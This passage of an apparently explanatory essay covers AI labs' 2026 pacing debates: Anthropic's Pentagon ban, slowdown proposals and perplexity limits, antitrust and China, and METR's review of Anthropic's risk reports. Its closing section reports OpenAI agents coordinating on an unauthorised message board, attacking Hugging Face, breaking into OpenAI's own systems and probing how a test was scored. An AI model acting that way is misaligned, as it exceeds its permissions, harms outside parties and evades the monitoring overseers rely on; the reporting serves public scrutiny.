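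Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, closing at $106.45, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. The rise shows at most that a six-week delay did not make the shares collapse. It would support the idea of a race to the top if investors were rewarding caution, but the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were moving sharply anyway. Anthropic's value had reached $2 trillion on its first day on the stock market and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, and the week before the announcement the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83. They were up only about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when the essay was already public, so other news may have caused some of the later rise. Investors may also have liked Amodei's proposals for regulation, or have expected a worse delay.

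### Refusing the military

A company can also hold back by turning down a customer. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War (the Pentagon) and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. In September 2025 the department insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

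Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to unrestricted use. He argued that today's AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he also accepted that the military must make operational decisions and said the two exceptions covered only broad areas of use.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The Defense Department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

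The government argues that the military must be able to rely on its software. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, which had stopped it from performing some tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the department could reasonably fear a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights.

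These are good reasons for the department to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to ban contractors from using Claude in their work for it. The government argued, however, that a clean break was better than reviewing each system in turn. Two courts have reached different results.

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocks most of the government's measures |
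| April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refuses to suspend the designation it is reviewing |
| 27 August | Lin strikes down the designation made under the other law |
| 25 September | Three D.C. Circuit judges uphold the designation before them, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government urges the full court to refuse |

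The results differ partly because the laws do. The law in Lin's case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she held that enforcing a contract in good faith was neither. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority there decided that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. National Law Review warns that this reading could even cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

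The courts also disagreed about whether the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Lin found that it had, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the dispute was about a contract term, not the company's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. By 18 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). It probably will, Morse thinks, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

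Other developers did not join Anthropic's refusal. The department had already contracted Google, OpenAI and xAI to supply models for its AI platform, GenAI.mil. Soon after the government moved against Anthropic, OpenAI reached a deal with the department that lacked the constraints Anthropic had sought. Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of two uses it thought wrong, but probably did little to prevent the use of other companies' models for them.

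Anthropic could afford to refuse because the contract was small for a company of its size. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's value had reportedly risen to more than $900 billion since the ban. A smaller company that depended on defence contractors might not survive the same treatment, so the ban gives other suppliers a strong reason to accept whatever terms the department wants.

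## Whether rivals may agree to slow down together

When OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026, neither could be sure the other would follow. The heads of both companies now want the industry to agree on limits, so that a careful company doesn't lose its lead to a careless one. Such an agreement might be illegal, and critics call it a cartel.

### How an agreement could work

In the earlier example of a two-company race, either company gains 10.5 by rushing, whatever its rival does. Suppose both agree to be careful and to fine any company that rushes. If inspectors always catch a cheat, a fine above 10.5 is enough to keep both careful. If they catch only one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed 105, which is more than the winner's prize.

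The companies might not need fines. Suppose each will start rushing as soon as it notices that the other has. A company that cheats then gets 53 if its rival doesn't notice and 12.5 if the rival notices in time to rush too. Keeping the agreement gets it 42.5, so cheating is worse on average once the rival has more than about a 26% chance of noticing in time.

An agreement to slow down needs a shared measure of progress, a limit, a way to check compliance and a response to cheating. The rest is of little use without a way to check. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier do so "in a verifiable manner". Two companies could both promise this and keep racing if neither could verify that the other had slowed.

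### Four proposals from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They turned to the government because a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was encouraged by the number of signatures and by the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the statement doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, and employees can't bind their employers.

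Amodei went further on 12 September with a three-step plan. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which is the only step that commits Anthropic to anything. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. He saw little sense in a pause when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

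On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed capability thresholds that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. He named no first limit or starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Pachocki didn't settle what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it.

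Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also want a limit on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. This is a serious promise, but it doesn't include a condition for acting on it that an outsider could check. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

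| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | What its author must now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | Nothing yet; it asks for the means to slow down | Not settled | Nothing |
| Amodei's three steps | The rate of progress | Embedded evaluators | Admit evaluators to Anthropic |
| Pachocki's thresholds | The level of capability, until monitoring improves | Not settled | Nothing, though OpenAI has published its own scores |
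| Altman and Brockman's essay | The level of capability, including relative to people | Not settled | Avoid building superintelligence that people can't control |

Limiting how fast AI models improve can have very different effects from limiting how capable they may become. A company that obeys a speed limit can keep improving its models even if its monitoring gets no better. If it instead has to stop at a capability threshold until its monitoring improves, it must wait for as long as the monitoring research takes, which gives it a strong reason to fund that research. It also has a strong reason to declare the research a success, so someone else should decide whether it has succeeded.

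### Measuring progress by perplexity

Pachocki's proposed measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text. Researchers give the model a passage it has not seen and ask it to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. They then look at the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ the geometric mean of those probabilities

If a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token passage, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

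OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which falls towards zero as predictions improve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the levels at which the company saw new abilities. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, which researchers normally use.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw, or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 converses fluently |
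| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 makes good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model answers a series of long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

The last row gives the best argument for the measure. Safety frameworks mostly test for dangers someone has already thought of, while a limit on perplexity would also make companies stop and look for dangers nobody has thought of yet. A perplexity limit is also better than a compute limit in one respect, because companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same chips. Tenobrus of METR makes this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

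Pachocki admits that companies' scores are hard to compare because they use different test passages and training data. This would make a shared limit hard to apply, since a drop of only 0.23 separates GPT-3.5 from the model that solved the mathematical problems. If easier test passages lowered one company's score by 0.1, two equally capable models could fall on opposite sides of the limit. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief raised the same problem, and Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

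A company could also stop just short of the perplexity limit and make its model more dangerous in other ways. For example, letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable without changing its perplexity, as Pachocki notes in the list of weaknesses that Mint's *Explained* quotes. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements, but the agreement would then depend on those measurements too.

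Some text is impossible to predict, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows how low it is. As models approach that floor, each small drop may bring a larger jump in ability. Equal steps in perplexity would then be a poor basis for a series of limits.

### Why an agreement may be illegal

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, identifies three kinds of safety cooperation that could break it:

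- Companies limit output, for example by agreeing to release no model above a certain ability for six months.
- They divide up a market. One might agree to build models for biology and leave programming to its rival.
- They exchange sensitive information, such as the dates of their next training runs, which could also help them coordinate prices or releases.

The rule on exchanging information complicates a joint slowdown because companies need to see each other's plans to know whether a rival has slowed down.

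Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance placing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, without waiting for Congress.

That would help companies that want to develop a test together, but it might not protect an agreement to delay new models. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies would have to explain why their safety argument is different.

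### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Such a waiver could let rivals discuss how to test whether agents can switch off their monitors, but it is less clear that it would let them agree to delay their next models. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the request more broadly, as asking for permission to agree on the rate of progress.

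Legal writers disagree about whether companies need a waiver. The Lawfare article on coordinated pauses argues that legal uncertainty already discourages safety cooperation, whether or not companies' fears are justified, and that policymakers should offer clearer protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. PYMNTS reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

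I think companies can probably share testing methods without an antitrust waiver if they keep commercial plans out of the discussion. Agreeing to limit progress is much riskier. Even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, customers could still sue.

Four customers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on 18 September 2026. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other paid subscribers across the country. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they claim that the four companies made an illegal deal, mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. They also cite the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions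 less valuable, but accept that each company may decide by itself to slow down for safety.

The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. Amodei described coordination as a future step that would need government support. The companies also didn't act as if they had a deal, since OpenAI paused its most capable models in September while Anthropic kept updating its own. But even a weak case can make company lawyers wary of future meetings.

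The White House Accord, signed 11 days after the customers sued, changes little. The government would look inconsistent if it prosecuted the signatories for attending the standards meetings it had encouraged. But the Accord doesn't limit anyone's progress, and it can't override an act of Congress or take away a customer's right to sue.

Congress could avoid most of the problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a law have not made a deal with one another. Antitrust law also generally protects rivals who lobby for a law together, so the July statement is a poor basis for a lawsuit. Amodei has written that regulation covering every American frontier developer would be the most effective way to pace development, since it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate.

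### Protecting the leaders

A law wouldn't satisfy critics who think pacing mainly serves the companies proposing it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies, since only established ones could afford to comply. It also objects to METR as an evaluator because part of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to impose them on everyone else.

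How much pacing protects the leaders depends on the rule. A small developer may have to spend nearly as much on audits and security as a large one, so those duties are a greater burden on newcomers. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting companies below a certain size, as California did in parts of SB 53. A threshold for the most capable models puts the leaders at a disadvantage, because they have to wait while everyone else catches up. Limiting how fast each company can advance could suit the leader better, since it would stop a faster rival from overtaking it. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed limiting the rate of progress, which is a good reason for someone else to write the rule, though it doesn't make him insincere.

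In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a dangerous race. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he thinks people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

Amodei partly agrees. In his November essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Pacing also has support outside the industry. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Eight days before Amodei's first essay, the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged developers to work together on pacing, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026). This outside support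 weakens the claim that pacing is only a scheme by the leading companies, but it doesn't answer Karpf, because the companies still hold most of the information a legislator would need to choose a limit.

### Washington, Beijing and the American lead

The Trump administration's main objection is that China would not slow down. Days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). After the essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". He asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express cites an old answer from the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

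How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on what China does and how Chinese companies make progress. Suppose American and Chinese companies normally advance equally fast, but the Americans work at half speed for a year while the Chinese continue at full speed. The Americans would lose six months of their lead. If Chinese developers rely on American chips, or train their models on answers from American ones, cutting off that help would reduce the loss. Amodei wants to do this through export controls and tighter security. He and Mowshowitz think the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

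The same controls make an agreement less attractive to China. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with four outcomes. Both countries may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but distrust each other, or the leader may pause while the country behind sprints to catch up. Amodei plans for the last outcome. In the model, a greater fear of catastrophe stops the country behind from sprinting, but taking away its chips doesn't. Sharing evidence about incidents might therefore do more for an agreement than export controls, although the controls would still protect the American lead if there were no agreement.

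China has expressed concern that American AI leaders are coordinating their calls for a slowdown to stop it from catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance. Amodei's support for chip controls makes that suspicion understandable.

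Checking compliance would be harder between countries than between companies. Amodei describes four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, for which he cites the American-Soviet SALT arms agreements as a model. SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count, but from outside, a data centre training a more capable model looks much like one answering users' questions. Perplexity scores wouldn't solve this, because each government would have to trust the other's figures or send inspectors.

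The two governments have taken one small step with the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline doesn't limit either country, but it could spread evidence that makes a limit more attractive.

American policy could also change. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and some lawmakers are discussing a dedicated Senate committee on AI. Trump still opposes broad restrictions and could veto a bill.

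### Whether pacing is enough

Observer's commentator would slow only the release of new models, but that would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The extra year or two Amodei asks for would be enough only if alignment research progressed rapidly in that time. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's idea of responsible practice is anywhere near adequate, and he wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it.

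Amodei's November essay leaves unclear whether he would support rivals slowing down together. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but one of his reasons is that authoritarian states might build AI first, which would not apply if they paused too. His other reasons are AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. If he is wrong about safety, a slower pace may only postpone the disaster. A threshold like Pachocki's handles that risk better because companies would wait until the research was done, whether that took one year or fourteen. Companies would find an open-ended wait much harder to accept than a fixed delay.

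## Whether companies tell the public the truth about risk

A legislator who wants to limit how fast AI advances has to know how fast it is advancing now. In 2026 only the developers had the data to measure that, so any limit depended on whether they reported it honestly.

### Four tests

Honest communication about risk has to pass four tests:

- Truth: the statements are accurate, and the company has good grounds for making them.
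- Completeness: the company leaves out nothing that would change a reasonable person's decision.
- Timing: the facts come out early enough for people to act on them.
- Consistency: customers, investors, legislators and the public all hear the same thing.

Suppose a developer finds in March that its monitor misses a tenth of its agents' attempts to break the rules. In April it tells investors that it has solved the problem, and in September it tells the public that the monitor "catches most attempts". The September statement is true, but the company left out the failure rate, waited six months to tell the public anything, and gave investors a more favorable account.

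A company can also understate a danger by choosing a unit that makes it look small. Business Today reported that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made in August 2026 and found that its online monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions. Anthropic published both the total and the percentage, so readers can calculate this number themselves. A less open company could give only the percentage, or test a weaker model than the one its staff use.

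Overstating a danger does harm too. Rivals may hurry to match an ability that doesn't exist, and legislators may prepare for the wrong problem. People who have heard a false alarm are less likely to listen to the next warning. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not have known this in February, so the warning wasn't dishonest, but it made later warnings easier to dismiss.

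### What the leaders have said

Altman made his remark about the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted it to him and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered the question about jobs. After another witness pointed out that he had not given his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, but he did not mention extinction.

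Two weeks later Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and Hassabis also signed it, along with hundreds of researchers and other public figures.

The 2023 statement was timely, since it came years before anyone expected such a catastrophe, but it was far from complete. It gave no date and did not mention what would make the signatories who were building the technology stop. It also gave no probability, so readers could not tell whether these signatories thought the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 4. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Altman was also inconsistent, because he gave senators, who could have passed a law, a milder warning than newspaper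 readers got two weeks later.

The statements of 2026 are easier to check. In May, according to Axios, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. In September, Amodei warned that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. A dated forecast can embarrass the person who made it if it proves wrong, which is a good reason to take it more seriously than a general expression of concern. Amodei also wrote in September that AI was speeding up AI research, and outside evaluators confirmed this from Anthropic's own data within eight weeks.

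Consistency is still a problem. After the White House Accord, Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place", although its chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the remark in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The two positions are compatible if everyone slows down and Anthropic stays in front. But someone who hears only the call for a slowdown will probably think Anthropic is more willing to give up its lead than it is.

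### Whether the warnings are marketing

A company that warns its product could end the world is also telling customers that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who predict doom and people who sell AI exaggerate its powers in much the same way. Other critics go further and treat the warnings as advertising.

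If executives warned about AI risks only to promote their companies, they would have started once they had something to sell. They would talk about distant, impressive dangers and keep quiet about ordinary failures. People with no stake in AI companies would mostly disagree with the warnings, and an outsider given access to a company would find less danger than it had advertised.

Some of the evidence is consistent with the view that companies benefit from warning about risk. GPT-2 got far more attention as a model too dangerous to release than it would have got as a slightly better text generator. Axios described Anthropic's identity as "wrapped around warning the world about AI risk", and a distinctive identity helps a company recruit. Amodei published his September essay about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

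Other evidence doesn't fit the claim that warnings about AI are advertising. Altman's 2015 warning came before he had an AI company to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and Bengio, an academic, has given similar warnings. Companies have also admitted to failures that reflect badly on them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, but he changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* because the company was revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

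The prediction about outsiders fails most clearly. When METR gained inside access to Anthropic, it found that research was speeding up more than the company's public report had suggested. A company that used fear as advertising would have wanted everyone to know that, especially before a share sale.

A narrower version of the charge is still plausible. Companies may be comfortable with warnings about AI in general, which make the whole field look important, and much less comfortable with specific facts that could bring regulation or frighten customers. Anthropic's August report is at least consistent with this. But a company's motive for giving a warning doesn't settle whether the warning is true, so the sensible response is to check the evidence.

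### Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders have reviewed Anthropic's first two risk reports. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its broad questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

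METR had good reason to distrust surveys. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

The second report came out on 14 August and ran to 186 pages. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The discovery of the eleven-month gap also led it to revise an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less sure of it, because its models had reached the top of its best tests. Readers can see from these changes which way the danger is moving, but they learn less about its size, since "low" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million.

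Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's own review of the company's assessment of misalignment. This review may catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it isn't independent. METR staff reviewed the same part of the report, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. That speaks well of Anthropic in this case, but when a company holds a veto, the public sees only the reviews that the company allows.

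Anthropic wrote in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the research was yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Outsiders already had some reason to doubt this. Anthropic had reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) put that figure into several standard economic models, and in all of them the output of Anthropic's researchers had more than doubled. But Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

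### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argued that only direct evidence from inside AI developers, not public tests, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR collected that kind of evidence at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, internal surveys, and records of how much code staff wrote and how much they spent on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, and its team met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

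METR's main estimate uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR estimates that the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one.

The estimate depends on models that the public has never seen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was also able to include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. With those included, the results no longer fit the explanation that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate had not changed. Someone looking only at released models could still argue for that explanation.

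| Evidence | What METR found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Index of test scores | Rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Favours tasks with checkable answers |
| Training compute | Faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration | Rules out one cause without identifying another |
| Staff polls and interviews | Users of the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive on average | People judge their own speed badly |
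| Search for bottlenecks | Nothing significant likely to block further progress for 12 months | METR changed its mind several times as it learned more |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most project staff accept the estimate, but they still disagree among themselves. They think AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, although other causes played a large part in late 2025.

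The figure could be too high if Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow, because a low starting rate makes later progress look fast. It could be too low if the index misses some of the models' practical effects, as it sometimes has. A doubling on well-specified tasks, such as fixing a program until it passes its tests, also doesn't imply a doubling on vaguer ones, such as choosing which research question matters.

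METR published its review of the August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the same day, 5 November. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

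This does not prove that Anthropic wrote anything false. The company compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. If progress rose from 1 unit a year to 2, and AI supplied 0.6 units of the increase, the company would still make 1.4 units a year without AI. Progress would have doubled, but AI would have made the company only about 1.4 times as fast. METR's figure is also for October, three months after the models in the report.

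The August report was therefore more incomplete than inaccurate. Readers who learned that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research would not have guessed that the pace of overall progress might be close to doubling. Anthropic may simply have been slow to recognise the change. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and Anthropic raised its estimate to at least 1.5 in a September document on a new model.

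### What Anthropic removed, and what it told investors

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that it had relied on hidden evidence and list much of what was missing. It warned that the public now has to trust METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

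Anthropic told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but still thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

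On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to disclose that it had met its research threshold. The threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration. Anthropic wrote that it based its conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

METR's Ajeya Cotra had read her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's framework, and thought the company had apparently crossed the threshold already. An investor who read only the prospectus would have thought the problem lay mostly in the future. Still, Anthropic did tell investors about the problem before they bought shares, and it could have argued that METR's findings were too uncertain to settle the matter.

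### The break-ins of 2026

The public needs to know when an incident happened, when the company noticed it and when it told anyone to judge whether the company disclosed it in time. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's technical report and other accounts give most of the dates.

| Event | When it happened | When someone noticed | When the public heard | Who disclosed it first |
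|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents communicate in unexpected ways, then cause an outage | May and early July | Before the attack on Hugging Face | August | OpenAI |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | 11–12 July | By 16 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Agents break into OpenAI's own research systems | 19 July | By August | August | OpenAI |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) published its own account on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. California's SB 53 provides a rough yardstick. It gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's emergency office, though many break-ins would not meet its definition. By that standard, OpenAI reported the attack reasonably quickly, but it was much slower to disclose the warning signs that, according to Axios, it had seen weeks earlier. That information would have been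 more useful to Hugging Face in June than in August.

The early accounts also contained mistakes. At the end of July Fortune reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass a test. A month later the outside investigators concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face revised its account several times, correcting how long the attack had lasted, what the data was and which other companies had been involved. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks Hugging Face's cautious first notice was right given what the company knew on 16 July. Waiting for a complete account would have left customers uninformed for at least another two weeks, so an early notice with dated corrections is usually better than a late one with no mistakes.

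OpenAI let two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but it limited their scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the warning signs in May, the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state these limits near the start of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

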